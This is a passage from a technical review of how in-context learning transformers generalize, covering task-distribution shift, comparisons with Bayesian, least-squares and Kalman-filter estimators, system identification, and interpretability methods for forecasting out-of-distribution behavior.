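In contrast to these successes, Hill and colleagues' networks trained on weights from a subspace and failed on weights perpendicular to it. The most obvious difference is that even a very small cap spans the whole space, whereas tasks from a subspace have no component in the missing directions, so nothing in training rewards the network for estimating one. This fits the condition Kwon and colleagues proved for linear attention, that test tasks must lie in the span of the training tasks.

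But the small caps also span the space, and networks trained on them still fail. Weak coverage of some directions might explain the failures for the smallest caps. In a 15° cap in ten dimensions, the average squared component of a task is about 0.945 along $v$ and only 0.006 along each of the nine other directions, so errors in those nine directions add little to the training loss. Goddard and colleagues saw a related effect in a network trained on a 45° cap. Early in training, it used only the part of each input along $v$, and it learned to use the other directions later.

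Weak coverage can't explain the failure of the 90° cap, however. On a half-sphere, the average squared component is exactly one tenth in every direction, the same as on the full sphere. These training tasks are as varied as possible by the standards of persistent excitation, yet the network still did worse on the missing half. So spanning every direction seems necessary in these experiments but isn't sufficient, even when all directions are equally strong. The half-sphere has no tasks with a negative component along $v$, which the transformers apparently needed, although an estimator that is linear in the outputs wouldn't.

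### Tasks that are rare rather than impossible

The Bayesian account is on firmer ground when the test tasks are unlikely under the training prior but still possible. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, study a Bayesian predictor with $T$ samples in its context. They prove that the expected distance between the tasks it infers and the true task $\theta^*$ (measured by a Rényi divergence of order $\rho$, with $0<\rho<1$) is at most

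$$\frac{1+\rho}{(1-\rho)\,T}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)} + O\Big(\frac{\log T}{T}\Big)$$

where $\pi$ is the density of the training tasks. The predictor may thus need more examples for tasks that were rare in training, and how many more depends on the tails of $\pi$. Take a one-dimensional prior with variance 1 and a task ten standard deviations from the center. The logarithm is about 51 for a Gaussian prior, but only 9.7 for Student's $t$-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tails fall off much more slowly. At two standard deviations the Gaussian has the lower value, 2.9 against 3.7.

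Azizian and Hasan predicted from theory that heavy-tailed training priors should help under large task shifts, but should lose their advantage when training includes few distinct tasks, because a network needs many samples to learn from rare extremes. They then trained transformers on priors with equal variance and different tails, and moved the center of the test tasks away from zero. In linear regression with unlimited training tasks, the Gaussian prior did best for small shifts and the heavy-tailed priors did best for large ones. The heavy-tailed priors lost this advantage when there were few training tasks. The prediction about large shifts also held for a random process that keeps returning to its mean. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, so it supports ranking the priors but not predicting the error itself.

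*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* offers something that the earlier arguments lacked, a way to get from a good match on training data to a guarantee on shifted data. Let $\mathcal E$ be the amount by which the network's error on the training distribution exceeds that of the Bayesian predictor. If the true functions and the network's predictions stay between $-R$ and $R$, then the paper's bound on the excess error for test tasks from a distribution $\mu$ is

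$$4R\sqrt{\big(\chi^2(\mu,\pi)+1\big)\,\mathcal E}\; +\; 2\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[(\text{error of the Bayesian predictor})^2\big]$$

$\chi^2(\mu,\pi)+1$ is the average, over training tasks, of the squared ratio of the test density to the training density. For example, it equals 10 if the test tasks come from a part of the prior that made up a tenth of training, with the same relative frequencies. The first term is then $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times what it would be without a shift. With $R = 1$ and $\mathcal E = 0.0001$, that term is about 0.13, so the guarantee is useful only if the match in training is very close. If even a few test tasks fall where the prior has no density, such as at the opposite pole when the prior covers only a cap, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

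In the paper's experiments, a 24-layer transformer learned smooth functions of a single linear combination of five inputs from 30 examples. Its error fell as the functions became smoother, at about the theoretically optimal rate. The errors were nearly the same under a moderate shift in the functions. According to the paper, fine-tuning may still be needed for tasks outside the support of the training prior.

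### Function families that training left out

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers on mixtures of function families. One mixture contained linear functions of 20 inputs, half dense (20 nonzero weights) and half sparse (two nonzero weights). The network trained on this mixture did about as well on each family as a network trained on that family alone. A network trained only on sparse functions did badly on dense ones, and vice versa. A Bayesian predictor with the same prior would behave similarly.

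The transformer did not behave like an exact Bayesian predictor on functions between the sparse and dense families. When the true function has four nonzero weights and the context contains 16 noiseless examples, no function with two nonzero weights fits the context exactly. A Bayesian predictor trained without noise would therefore rule out the sparse family and predict as if the function were dense. The transformer's predictions instead differed from those of the networks trained on either family alone, as if it still gave the sparse family some probability. This is evidence against the exact Bayesian description, but the transformer's accuracy didn't suffer.

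The failures were worse for one-dimensional functions. A network trained on straight lines and on sinusoids of varying frequency could fit either one, but not a weighted sum of the two. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated the sum, but when both mattered, they were erratic and followed neither the examples nor any obvious compromise. Predictions failed more gradually for sinusoids with unusual frequencies. About 100 of the billion training sequences had frequencies below 0.01 or above 5, and the network's predictions held up in the rarer parts of the training range before breaking down further out.

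The theorems on spans don't cover the sum of a line and a sinusoid in Yadlowsky and colleagues' experiment, because the sinusoid's frequency was unknown and enters the function nonlinearly. The sum does lie in the span of the training functions, so the span condition, taken literally, would predict success. Kwon and colleagues' network did learn combinations of cosines, but the three cosines had fixed frequencies, so only their coefficients were unknown and the task amounted to linear regression on three known features.

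### Which formula would have forecast each result

A researcher could have written down the Bayesian predictor for the training prior and the usual regression estimators before running any of these experiments. The table compares the results with what each would have predicted from the training distribution alone.

| Test | Outcome | Bayesian predictor with the training prior | Least squares or ridge regression |
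|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks after training on up to about 64 | Failure | Right | Wrong |
| New tasks after training on more than about 33,000 | Success | Wrong | Right |
| Weights outside the training subspace | Failure | Right, including the size of the error in Kwon and colleagues' test | Wrong |
| Tasks outside a cap smaller than 120° | Worse than inside | Right | Wrong |
| Tasks outside a cap of 120° or more | Success | Wrong | Right |
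| Large task shifts after Gaussian or heavy-tailed training | Heavy-tailed training wins | Right about the ranking | Bias grows with the weights after Gaussian training; no forecast for heavy tails |
| Sum of a line and a sinusoid | Erratic predictions | Right that it fails, but not how | Not applicable |

Neither column is correct in every case, and no formula gave the thresholds at which the networks switched from one column's behavior to the other's. Raventós et al. and Goddard et al. had to measure them by testing the trained networks on new tasks.

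## Filtering and system identification

Control theory describes in detail how the Kalman filter fails, so a transformer identified as a Kalman filter should be one of the easiest networks to predict. Filtering is also closer to how an engineer would use such a network, since the data come as one continuous recording. The theorems on linear time series cover only single attention layers, and the evidence on full transformers is experimental.

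### A match that comes too early for least squares

Balim and colleagues used systems with ten hidden states and five outputs. They filled $A$ and $C$ with random numbers, rescaled $A$ so that its largest eigenvalue was 0.95, and set the variances of both kinds of noise to 0.01. The training data had one 50-step trajectory from each of 20,000 systems. The match with the Kalman filter after about 20 steps, mentioned earlier, comes from tests on 1,000 new systems.

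In the master's thesis *In-Context Self-Supervised learning for Stochastic Optimal Control with Transformer architecture*, Devillers (2025) repeated the experiment and summed the forecast errors over all 50 steps. The total was 25.87 for the Kalman filter and 26.58 for the transformer. Not knowing the system therefore added only 0.71 to the transformer's error, about what the Kalman filter accumulates in one and a half steps. Recursive least squares, which predicted each output from the previous two, totaled 28.73.

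Balim and colleagues attribute the 20 steps to the amount of data needed to learn the system, which they put on the order of the number of states plus the number of outputs, or 15 here. But ordinary least squares would need much longer. Predicting from the previous two outputs means fitting ten coefficients for each output, with only 18 equations after 20 steps. The formula for Gaussian regressors, which is only roughly right for a time series, then gives a squared error about 140% ($10/7$) above the noise level. After 50 steps the error would still be 27% above it. A transformer that is near the optimum after 20 steps must be using what it learned in training about which systems are likely.

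How much the network could learn before it receives any context depends on the range of the entries of $A$, which differs between two versions of the paper. In the published version, Balim and colleagues draw them from between $-1$ and 1, but a revised preprint gives 0 to 1. A random matrix with only positive entries has one dominant eigenvalue, and its eigenvector points in nearly the same direction every time. For a ten-by-ten matrix, rescaling this eigenvalue to 0.95 leaves the others at around 0.17 or less, so disturbances in the other directions almost vanish within two steps. Such systems are all rather alike, and the network could learn most of what it needs in training. With entries of both signs, the eigenvalues are spread out and the systems differ much more, so the same match with the Kalman filter would be a bigger achievement.

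### When the system changes partway

In another test, Balim and colleagues replaced the system with a new random one after 50 steps. The errors of the transformer and the Kalman filter both jumped. The filter couldn't adapt because it still had the old matrices, but the transformer returned to its earlier accuracy at around step 100. This recovery was much slower than the 20 steps it needed at the start, which Balim and colleagues attribute to the old system's data still being in the context.

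Least squares without forgetting predicts a delay for this reason. If the two systems excite the regressors about equally, its estimate should be halfway to the new system at step 100 and 90% of the way at step 500. A quarter of the excess squared error should therefore remain at step 100. The transformer recovered slowly, as predicted, but apparently more completely than least squares without forgetting would.

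Devillers's slightly different explanation is that the transformer has a context window of fixed length. If the window holds 50 steps, like the training trajectories, then the last observation of the old system drops out at step 100, exactly when the transformer had recovered. Least squares on a sliding window would recover at the same point. We can't rule out growing memory, because the last quarter of the excess error might be hard to see in a plot of average errors. Changing the system after 200 steps would distinguish the two. Least squares with growing memory would then take four times as long to recover, while a sliding window of 50 steps would still take 50 steps.

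In Devillers's replication, the errors over the whole trajectory were 49.42 for the transformer, 51.97 for recursive least squares and 50.88 for the Kalman filter. These totals include the steps before the change, so they are a poor measure of recovery speed.

### What a change of noise should do

Balim and colleagues also trained a transformer with both noise variances at 0.1 and tested it at other noise levels. Its accuracy relative to the Kalman filter got worse, especially when the noise increased. Whether the theory predicts this depends on which noise changed.

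Take a system with a single state, $s_{t+1} = a s_t + \varepsilon_t$ and $y_t = s_t + \nu_t$, where the process noise $\varepsilon_t$ has variance $q$ and the measurement noise $\nu_t$ has variance $r$. Let $P$ be the variance of the filter's error in predicting the next state. When a new output arrives, the filter attributes a share

$$K = \frac{P}{P+r}$$

of its forecast error to the state and the rest to measurement noise. (The gain $L$ in the earlier formula for the filter is $aK$.) In the long run, $P$ satisfies

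$$P = \frac{a^2 P r}{P+r} + q$$

Dividing by $r$ and writing $p = P/r$ gives

$$p = \frac{a^2 p}{p+1} + \frac{q}{r}, \qquad K = \frac{p}{p+1}$$

so $K$ depends on the noise only through the ratio $q/r$. The table shows what happens for $a = 0.9$ if a filter keeps the gain that suits $q = r = 1$:

| Process noise $q$ | Measurement noise $r$ | Best $K$ | Squared forecast error with best $K$ | Squared forecast error with $K = 0.60$ |
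|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.60 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.22 | 12.7 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 11.7 | 12.8 |

If the Kalman filter's process and measurement noise variances both rise tenfold, the old filter is still optimal. If only the measurement noise variance rises tenfold, the old gain is almost three times the optimal gain, and the squared error is 14% above the optimum. If only the process noise variance rises tenfold, the old gain is too low, and the squared error is 9% above the optimum.

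The paper doesn't specify whether both variances changed in the test or only one, and the two possibilities have quite different implications. Its reference to a different "noise level" suggests that both changed together, but isn't conclusive.

If both noise covariances change by the same factor $c$, and all the systems start from exactly zero with only noise driving them, every state and output becomes $\sqrt{c}$ times as large. This is equivalent to a change of units, so the Kalman filter with its old gain stays optimal at every step. Plain least squares also scales its forecasts correctly. If the transformer's error grows faster than the Kalman filter's, the transformer isn't implementing either method and has the same weakness as the regression networks that failed on larger outputs.

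A Bayesian predictor could also have this weakness in a mild form. Its training prior fixes the noise variances, so it attributes large outputs to other parameters. For example, let $y_t = c_0 s_t + \nu_t$ with $a = 0.9$, and suppose the prior fixes $a$ at its true value but only restricts $c_0$ to between 0 and 1. Training uses $q = r = 1$. At test time $c_0 = 0.5$ and both variances are 4. The best $K$ for this system is 0.35 before and after the change. But even $c_0 = 1$ can't fully account for outputs this large if the variances are fixed at 1, so with enough data the predictor's estimate of $c_0$ approaches 1 and it uses $K = 0.60$. Its squared forecast error is then 6% above the optimum. A failure after changing both variances would therefore count against the Kalman filter and least squares, but a small failure would be compatible with a Bayesian predictor.

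If only the measurement noise changed, a transformer that had learned a fixed gain should fail. Theory gives the size of the loss and a reason for it to be larger when the noise increases. In the one-state example, the loss is 14% when $r$ is raised tenfold and 9% when it is lowered tenfold. Changing only the process noise reverses these figures, so it fits the reported pattern less well. A real system with ten states would have different losses, but one can compute them in the same way before running the test.

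The published result is therefore not evidence for or against the Kalman filter as a description of this network. Two separate tests would resolve the ambiguity. One would multiply recorded trajectories by a constant, and the other would add measurement noise without changing the process noise.

### Correlated noise

Balim and colleagues trained another transformer on systems in which the noise at each step is the sum of the latest five random shocks. The transformer clearly outperformed their Kalman filter, which had the correct noise variance but modeled the noise as independent from step to step. In Devillers's replication, the total errors were 31.27 for the transformer, 41.00 for recursive least squares and 52.39 for the Kalman filter, although the error curves differed somewhat in shape from the originals.

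The comparison is a little unfair because a Kalman filter can handle this kind of noise if the previous four shocks are added to the hidden state. With ten states and five outputs, this adds 60 variables, and the enlarged filter is again optimal if the shocks are Gaussian. So the transformer beat a filter with the wrong noise model, and the experiment can't show how far it was from the best possible forecast.

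The transformer in this experiment trained on correlated noise, so the experiment also does not test distribution shift. Such a test would give correlated noise to a transformer trained only on independent noise. If that transformer implements the ordinary Kalman filter, it should lose about as much accuracy as the filter did here.

### Systems that forget slowly

One of the failures Balim and colleagues report occurred without distribution shift. They trained a transformer on systems whose matrix $A$ is upper triangular, with diagonal entries between $-0.95$ and $0.95$ and entries above the diagonal between $-1$ and $1$. On new systems of the same kind, it matched the Kalman filter less closely than the original transformer did on the kind of systems it was trained on.

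In these systems, the effects of a disturbance take longer to fade, and they may grow first. A small example is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^t = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9^t & t\,0.9^{t-1} \\ 0 & 0.9^t \end{pmatrix}$$

A disturbance of size 1 in the second state raises the first state by 3.9 after nine or ten steps. After 50 steps, the length of a training trajectory, the first state is still raised by 0.29. In a one-state system with $a = 0.9$, the same disturbance would have an effect of only 0.005 after 50 steps.

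Balim and colleagues connect the failure to their generalization theorem, which bounds how much worse a trained transformer does than the best transformer of its kind on new systems from the training distribution. The bound falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{MT}$ for $M$ training systems and trajectories of length $T$. It also contains the factor $C_\rho/(1-\rho)$, where $C_\rho\,\rho^t$ limits how much of a difference between two states can remain after $t$ steps. This factor is large when forgetting is slow, so the theorem allows a larger error in that case but does not imply one.

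The theory of the estimators doesn't predict the failure either. A Kalman filter's forecasts depend mostly on recent outputs, even if the system has a long memory. In the one-state example with $q = r = 1$, a disturbance keeps 35% of its size after ten steps, but each step multiplies an output's influence on later forecasts by $a(1-K) = 0.36$, leaving less than a ten-thousandth of that influence after ten steps. For least squares, Even and colleagues proved that a system's long memory hardly slows learning when the states are observed directly.

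Another possible cause is that these systems produce outputs of very different sizes. If both noise variances are 1, the first state in the two-state example has a long-run variance of 269. Changing the lower diagonal entry from $0.9$ to $-0.9$ reduces it to 8.2. The original systems had a common largest eigenvalue, which kept their outputs more uniform. Transformers have trouble with outputs of unusual size, so repeating the experiment with every trajectory divided by its own standard deviation would test this explanation. If the gap to the Kalman filter closed, slow forgetting would not be the cause. Balim and colleagues instead suggest longer contexts as a possible remedy.

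### Giving the network the system's parameters

If the context included $A$, $C$ and the noise covariances, a transformer would have everything a Kalman filter needs. The filter would then be a fixed calculation that a network could in principle carry out.

The only difficult operation is a matrix inverse, and there is a standard way to avoid it if the measurement noise is independent across outputs. Instead of processing all outputs of a time step together, the filter processes them one at a time. For an output $y$ with row $c^\top$ of the matrix $C$ and noise variance $r$, it computes

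$$k = \frac{P c}{c^\top P c + r}, \qquad \hat s \leftarrow \hat s + k\,(y - c^\top \hat s), \qquad P \leftarrow P - k\,c^\top P$$

where $P$ is now a covariance matrix. After the last output, it moves to the next time step with $\hat s \leftarrow A\hat s$ and $P \leftarrow APA^\top + Q$, where $Q$ is the covariance of the process noise. Everything reduces to sums, products and one division per output, which a transformer can approximate over a limited range, although training may not lead it to this calculation.

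*Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (2026) reports that transformers can infer hidden states well enough to predict the outputs of a wide family of linear and nonlinear systems. They need only a short context of past inputs and outputs, which may also include the system's parameters. When the parameters are included, "it implements the Kalman filter" could be a complete description of the network. Otherwise, the network must also estimate the system, and the description omits this step, which is the most likely to fail.

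Supplying the parameters also allows a test with ordinary data, in which the experimenter leaves the outputs unchanged and puts a wrong parameter in the context. Suppose that in the one-state example with $q = r = 1$, the context gives the measurement variance as 10. A Kalman filter would then use a gain of 0.22 instead of 0.60, and its squared forecast error would be 24% above the optimum. A network that estimates the noise from the outputs would have a smaller error. The Kalman filter hypothesis predicts the change in every forecast, so this test is about as demanding as editing the network's activations and much easier to do.

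For nonlinear systems, the usual baselines are the extended Kalman filter, which replaces the system with a linear approximation around the current estimate, and the particle filter, which tracks a large sample of possible states. Balim and colleagues compared a transformer with the extended Kalman filter on simulated quadrotors (drones with four rotors) moving in a vertical plane. The mass, arm length and moment of inertia varied fourfold between systems. The transformer was much more accurate. Devillers replicated this result and attributes the filter's errors to its linear approximation. The transformer evidently doesn't have this weakness, so a forecast of its accuracy based on the extended Kalman filter would have been too pessimistic.

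### From filtering to system identification

The systems considered so far were mostly driven by noise. In system identification, engineers apply a known input to a system and fit a model to the response. Forgione, Pura and Piga (2023), in *From system models to class models*, proposed training a transformer on a whole class of systems so that it can predict a new system's behavior from a recording, without anyone fitting a model to that system. They used two tasks. In the first, the network predicts the next output from past inputs and outputs. In the second, called simulation, it receives a recording and a new input sequence and must produce the entire output sequence that would follow.

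Their training data come from a simulator that generates new random systems at every step, so the network never receives the same system twice. It therefore gains nothing by memorizing individual systems, as Raventós and colleagues found regression networks did with tasks when trained on a short list of them. The network still depends on the class of systems the simulator generates.

In the simulation network, an encoder turns the recording into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder combines them with the new input. Forgione and colleagues interpret the encoder's output as a hidden representation of the system. This design suits the extraction method described earlier for regression. For a linear system, a researcher could keep the recording fixed, send many random input sequences to the decoder, and regress the simulated outputs on those inputs. The coefficients would give the response to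 a single pulse of the system that the network in effect simulates. The researcher could then compare this response, step by step, with the one that least squares estimates from the same recording.

### Unfamiliar classes of systems

Piga, Pura and Forgione (2023), in *On the adaptation of in-context learners for system identification*, tested in-context learners on systems outside the training class. They used linear systems of order 1 to 10 and varied the location of their poles, which are the eigenvalues of $A$. A pole's magnitude determines how slowly the response fades, and its phase (the angle in the complex plane) determines how fast the response oscillates.

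One training class had slowly decaying poles, with magnitudes from 0.8 to 0.97 and phases within 90 degrees of zero. The other had faster-decaying poles, with magnitudes from 0.5 to 0.75 and phases from 90 to 135 degrees. The test class allowed all magnitudes from 0.5 to 0.97 and all phases. Networks trained on either class alone did poorly on the test class. A network trained on an equal mixture of both had a much smaller gap between its training and test errors.

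The mixture's success is surprising because the two training classes together cover less than a third of the test class's range of pole magnitudes and phases, counting both poles in each complex-conjugate pair. No training system had poles from both classes' regions, and none had phases beyond 135 degrees. Few test systems have all their poles in one training region, so systems like those seen in training can't explain much of the improvement.

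Least squares would have wrongly forecast the behavior of the first two networks. With sufficiently varied input and no noise, regression on ten past inputs and ten past outputs recovers any of these systems from a few dozen steps, wherever the poles are. A Bayesian predictor with the exact training prior would have forecast these two networks correctly but underestimated the third, because it assigns zero probability to almost every system in the test class. Networks trained on narrow and wide spherical caps showed much the same pattern.

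Changing a system's poles also changes the inputs to the regression. Slow poles make neighboring outputs similar, while poles with phases near 180 degrees make them alternate in sign. The networks trained on one class may have failed because of the unfamiliar systems, the unfamiliar output patterns, or both. This experiment can't separate these causes because the system generates most of the regressors in a time series.

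An easier test would change only the input signal, but Piga and colleagues didn't run it. Their nonlinear systems, for example, always received white noise, which excites every frequency. In theory, if the recording contains a single sine wave, a network that does least squares should predict the response to that sine wave well and to other frequencies badly. If the recording contains enough frequencies to determine the system, an unfamiliar signal shape should not make the predictions worse. A failure in this second case would point to gaps in training coverage, as it did for regression inputs outside the training subspace.

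### Retraining on the new system

Piga and colleagues also studied fine-tuning on data from the system of interest. They began with a network trained on Wiener-Hammerstein systems, in which a signal passes through a linear system, then a nonlinear function without memory, then a second linear system. The network received 400 time steps of input and output and simulated the next 100. Its original training had taken 5.4 days, with 32 new systems at each of 6 million training steps.

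The team then fine-tuned the model separately on each of 50 new systems from the same class, using 100 training sequences of 500 steps per system. Fine-tuning reduced the errors and took about 20 minutes per system. They repeated the procedure with *parallel* Wiener-Hammerstein systems, which lie outside the training class. Fine-tuning helped again, although the validation error reached its minimum after about 6,000 training steps instead of 4,000.

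Fine-tuning used 50,000 observations of each system, while the network's context holds 400, so these improvements do not measure how badly the original network had failed. Almost any estimator would improve with 125 times as much data, including one that was optimal for the original context. Fine-tuning also improved performance on systems within the training class, where there was no shift to correct. Measuring the effect of the shift would require comparing the original network with an estimator suited to the parallel systems and given the same 400 observations.

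In a final experiment, Piga and colleagues extended the simulation from 100 to 1,000 steps. When they trained a network from scratch on the longer task, its loss stayed at the level of always answering zero for 250,000 training steps. When they started from the network already trained on 100 steps, the loss fell rapidly within 20,000 training steps. Its root-mean-square error over 1,000 steps ended at 0.113, compared with 0.103 for the original task, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. The team stopped the first run early, so that network might have started to learn eventually. But the two runs used the same architecture, class of systems and loss, and after comparable training on the long task, only the pretrained network had learned anything that could be identified as an estimator.

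## Predicting failure from internal activity

Most of the forecasts so far started from the name of an estimator, such as least squares or the Kalman filter. A name leaves out much of what researchers can measure inside a network, including whether the network uses several methods and which parts respond to a given input. Some researchers therefore try to predict failures from internal evidence without reducing it to one algorithm. Only part of this work concerns regression or linear systems. The rest uses strings of parentheses, language and images, so its implications for numerical estimation are less clear.

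### Two mechanisms that look like one estimator

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained transformers on time series in which several linear systems take turns. Each system has a random orthogonal matrix $U$, which rotates or reflects a five-dimensional state without changing its length, so $x_{i+1} = Ux_i$. There is no noise, and least squares gives the forecast

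$$\hat x_{i+1} = \hat U x_i, \qquad \hat U = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & \cdots & x_i\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x_0 & \cdots & x_{i-1}\end{pmatrix}^{+}$$

Six observations of a system give the five input-output pairs needed to determine $U$, so this pseudoinverse predictor is exact after that. It's also the Bayesian prediction for random orthogonal matrices, because $U$ is equally likely to send an unexplored direction to a vector or to its opposite.

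A training sequence has 251 positions and can switch between up to 25 systems. Each segment starts with a label that identifies its system. A system keeps the same label throughout a sequence but gets a new random one in the next sequence. When a system returns, it continues from where it stopped, so a network that has already received ten of its states has enough information to predict the next state as soon as the label appears.

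On a single uninterrupted system, the main network (12 layers, 2.4 million parameters) looked like a least-squares predictor. Its errors on early states closely matched those of the pseudoinverse predictor. By the end of the context, its median squared error was about 0.0002, compared with about 1 for always predicting zero.

The team then tested contexts containing ten states from each of several systems, followed by a label and the continuation of one system. Only the label shows which system is about to resume, so the network must use it to make the first prediction. For later predictions, the network can instead compare the latest state with what each system would have produced. It learned to make these later predictions much earlier in training. The ability to make the first prediction emerged abruptly, after about 15 million training sequences with one system in the context and about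 25 million with five.

A test with misleading labels showed that the network uses different information for the two kinds of prediction. When the final label belonged to a different system from the context, the prediction right after it was badly wrong, but later predictions hardly changed. With two systems, at a checkpoint after 20 million training sequences, the error one step later was about 0.02 whether the label was correct or misleading.

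In another test, every system in the context reached the same state right after the final label, so only the label still identified which system was running. The network's error on the next prediction rose from about 0.01 to about 1. A predictor that ignored the label and averaged the two candidates would have had an error of about 0.5, so the network wasn't a good Bayesian predictor either. Its predictions stayed much worse than usual even after another state had resolved the ambiguity.

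Labels have some influence on later predictions. When Daniels and colleagues used a label that had not appeared in the context, it had no effect at first, and the network kept predicting the old system correctly. After about 30 million training sequences, the network's later predictions suddenly got worse, as if it had partly started over on a new system.

To look for separate mechanisms inside the network, the team used edge pruning, which removes as many connections between a network's components as it can while keeping the error on a chosen task low. They pruned once for the prediction right after the label and once for the prediction after that:

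| Network | Connections | Error right after the label | Error one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Pruned for the prediction right after the label | 200 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Pruned for the prediction one step later | 40 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The two pruned circuits share no connections, which supports the idea of separate mechanisms. But each circuit's error on its own task is about five times the full network's, so some of the computation is missing. The pruning also used a single arrangement of five systems, and a network from an earlier training run whose matrices weren't uniformly distributed.

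### Why training doesn't reveal the difference

A simplified formula, which is not in the paper, shows how such a network can match one estimator in training and depart from it later. Let $A_1$ be a predictor that picks the system by its label and $A_2$ one that picks it by the latest state. Suppose the network combines them with a weight $g$ that can vary with the context:

$$M = g A_1 + (1-g)A_2, \qquad M - A_1 = (1-g)(A_2 - A_1)$$

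In training, the label and the state almost always indicate the same system. After enough observations, the two predictors agree and the network matches both for any value of $g$, so the training data barely constrain $g$. When the label is misleading, $A_2 - A_1$ is large and the prediction depends on $g$.

Daniels and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why the network doesn't learn to use the label everywhere. Training minimizes the average error over all positions, so it favors an approximate method that works at most of them. Once that method is accurate, little error remains to drive learning of a better one. The label-based method develops later, at positions where nothing else works, and doesn't automatically spread to the others.

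Someone who had identified least squares from the uninterrupted sequences would have wrongly predicted success when all the systems reached the same state, because the context still determined the answer. Finding the separate circuits beforehand would have been a useful warning. However, the team did the pruning after the behavioral tests, so it could only explain a failure they had already seen.

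They also looked for separate mechanisms in a language model, using training checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B and Spanish sentences with English translations. When the examples had meaningless labels, accuracy on the first token of the translation rose sharply after about 50,000 training steps. Accuracy on the second token was higher and improved more gradually. Replacing the usual label with an unfamiliar one didn't affect accuracy on the second token. These results fit the idea of two mechanisms, although in the linear systems an unfamiliar label did eventually disrupt later predictions.

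### Attention patterns that forecast a rule

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict networks' behavior on unfamiliar inputs from their internal activity on familiar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. In the training data, strings labeled true were properly nested, and strings labeled false had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could therefore succeed either by counting or by checking the nesting. The test strings, such as `))((`, had equal numbers of each but incorrect nesting, so the two rules gave opposite answers.

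The networks differed in depth, number of attention heads, weight decay and random seed, but all reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the test strings, 66 networks always gave the counting answer, 28 gave the nesting answer at least 90% of the time, and the others fell in between.

A position in a string violates the nesting rule if more parentheses have closed than opened by that point. The team looked for attention heads that separated violations from other positions when the network reached the end of a string. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on most test strings, and 68% of the networks that followed the rule had such a head.

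The researchers then compared this forecast with one based only on depth, number of heads and weight decay. They measured each forecast by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one (0.5 is guessing). On held-out networks, the forecast based on hierarchical heads scored 0.85 and the one based on training settings scored 0.95. On combinations of depth and weight decay absent from the data used to fit the forecasts, the settings forecast fell to 0.54 and the heads forecast to 0.73. Internal evidence was therefore unnecessary for networks similar to those already tested, but it predicted clearly better than the settings for new combinations.

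This forecast required knowing which rules to look for. Li and colleagues did about as well with general attention statistics unrelated to nesting (0.88 and 0.75), but they had to fit that forecast to networks whose behavior on the test strings they already knew.

The same approach worked less well for 79 larger networks that turned English statements into questions. Their training data fit both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary. Of the 59 networks with an attention head that attended strongly to the main auxiliary, 76% followed the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences. The paper's figures imply that about 67% of all 79 networks did, so finding such a head helped only a little in predicting which rule a network would follow.

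### When the pattern doesn't cause the behavior

If hierarchical heads implement the nesting rule, disabling them should make a network follow it less. The team tested this by forcing every head in a network to attend equally to all earlier positions. Some hierarchical heads always favored violations, and networks with these heads did follow the rule less after the edit. Others favored violations only when the string ended in a violation. Networks with these heads followed the rule more after the edit, so the heads seem to work against the rule even though their presence predicts that a network will follow it. In the question task, disabling the relevant heads changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point.

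The reversal appears only when the team classifies heads by their behavior on the test strings. When they classify heads by their behavior on familiar strings, as they did for the forecast, the edit tends to weaken the nesting rule for both kinds of head. Some heads change roles between the two sets of strings, which helps explain the difference.

The edit reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on those strings correlated weakly (0.24) with its effects on the test strings. Editing experiments on familiar inputs can therefore miss a component that matters a great deal on other inputs. Editing a component of a regression network might similarly have little effect until the network's inputs change.

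Some of the parentheses networks used a rule on unfamiliar strings that they didn't use on familiar ones. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 classified the test strings by their first symbol, outputting "true" whenever it was an opening parenthesis. On familiar strings, this rule would be right for every true string but only half the false ones. Its overall accuracy would be 75%, far below the networks' accuracy on those strings.

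Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the rest of the network overrides it only on familiar strings. Many one-layer networks seemed to pass through a phase of using it, and none of those trained with weight decay ended up with it. This is still a hypothesis, since nobody has isolated the circuit. If it's right, a regression network could also keep a crude early rule that no comparison with least squares on familiar contexts would reveal.

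### Checking whether the usual mechanism works on a new input

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied predicting whether a model will get a particular input right, which is a different problem from forecasting its general rule. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five language tasks. In one, the prompt mentions two people and then repeats one of the names, and the model has to output the other. Earlier research suggests that the model represents whether the correct name came first or second.

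Their best method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model has computed such a variable properly. The researchers first find a part of the activations that controls the variable, described by a matrix $Q$ with orthonormal rows. They then copy this part from a new prompt into a prompt that the model is known to answer correctly:

$$r = (I - Q^\top Q)\,r_{\text{known}} + Q^\top Q\, r_{\text{new}}$$

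If the variable's value in the new prompt is "second", the model should now output the second name from the known prompt. The researchers repeat this with several known prompts. The more reliably the output changes as expected, the more confident they are that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct.

They compared this with two simpler predictors: the probability that the model gave its own answer, and linear probes trained to predict correctness. The table gives AUROC scores for ranking correct answers above wrong ones after a change to the prompts. The last column gives the score for the better of two probes that the team placed without causal evidence.

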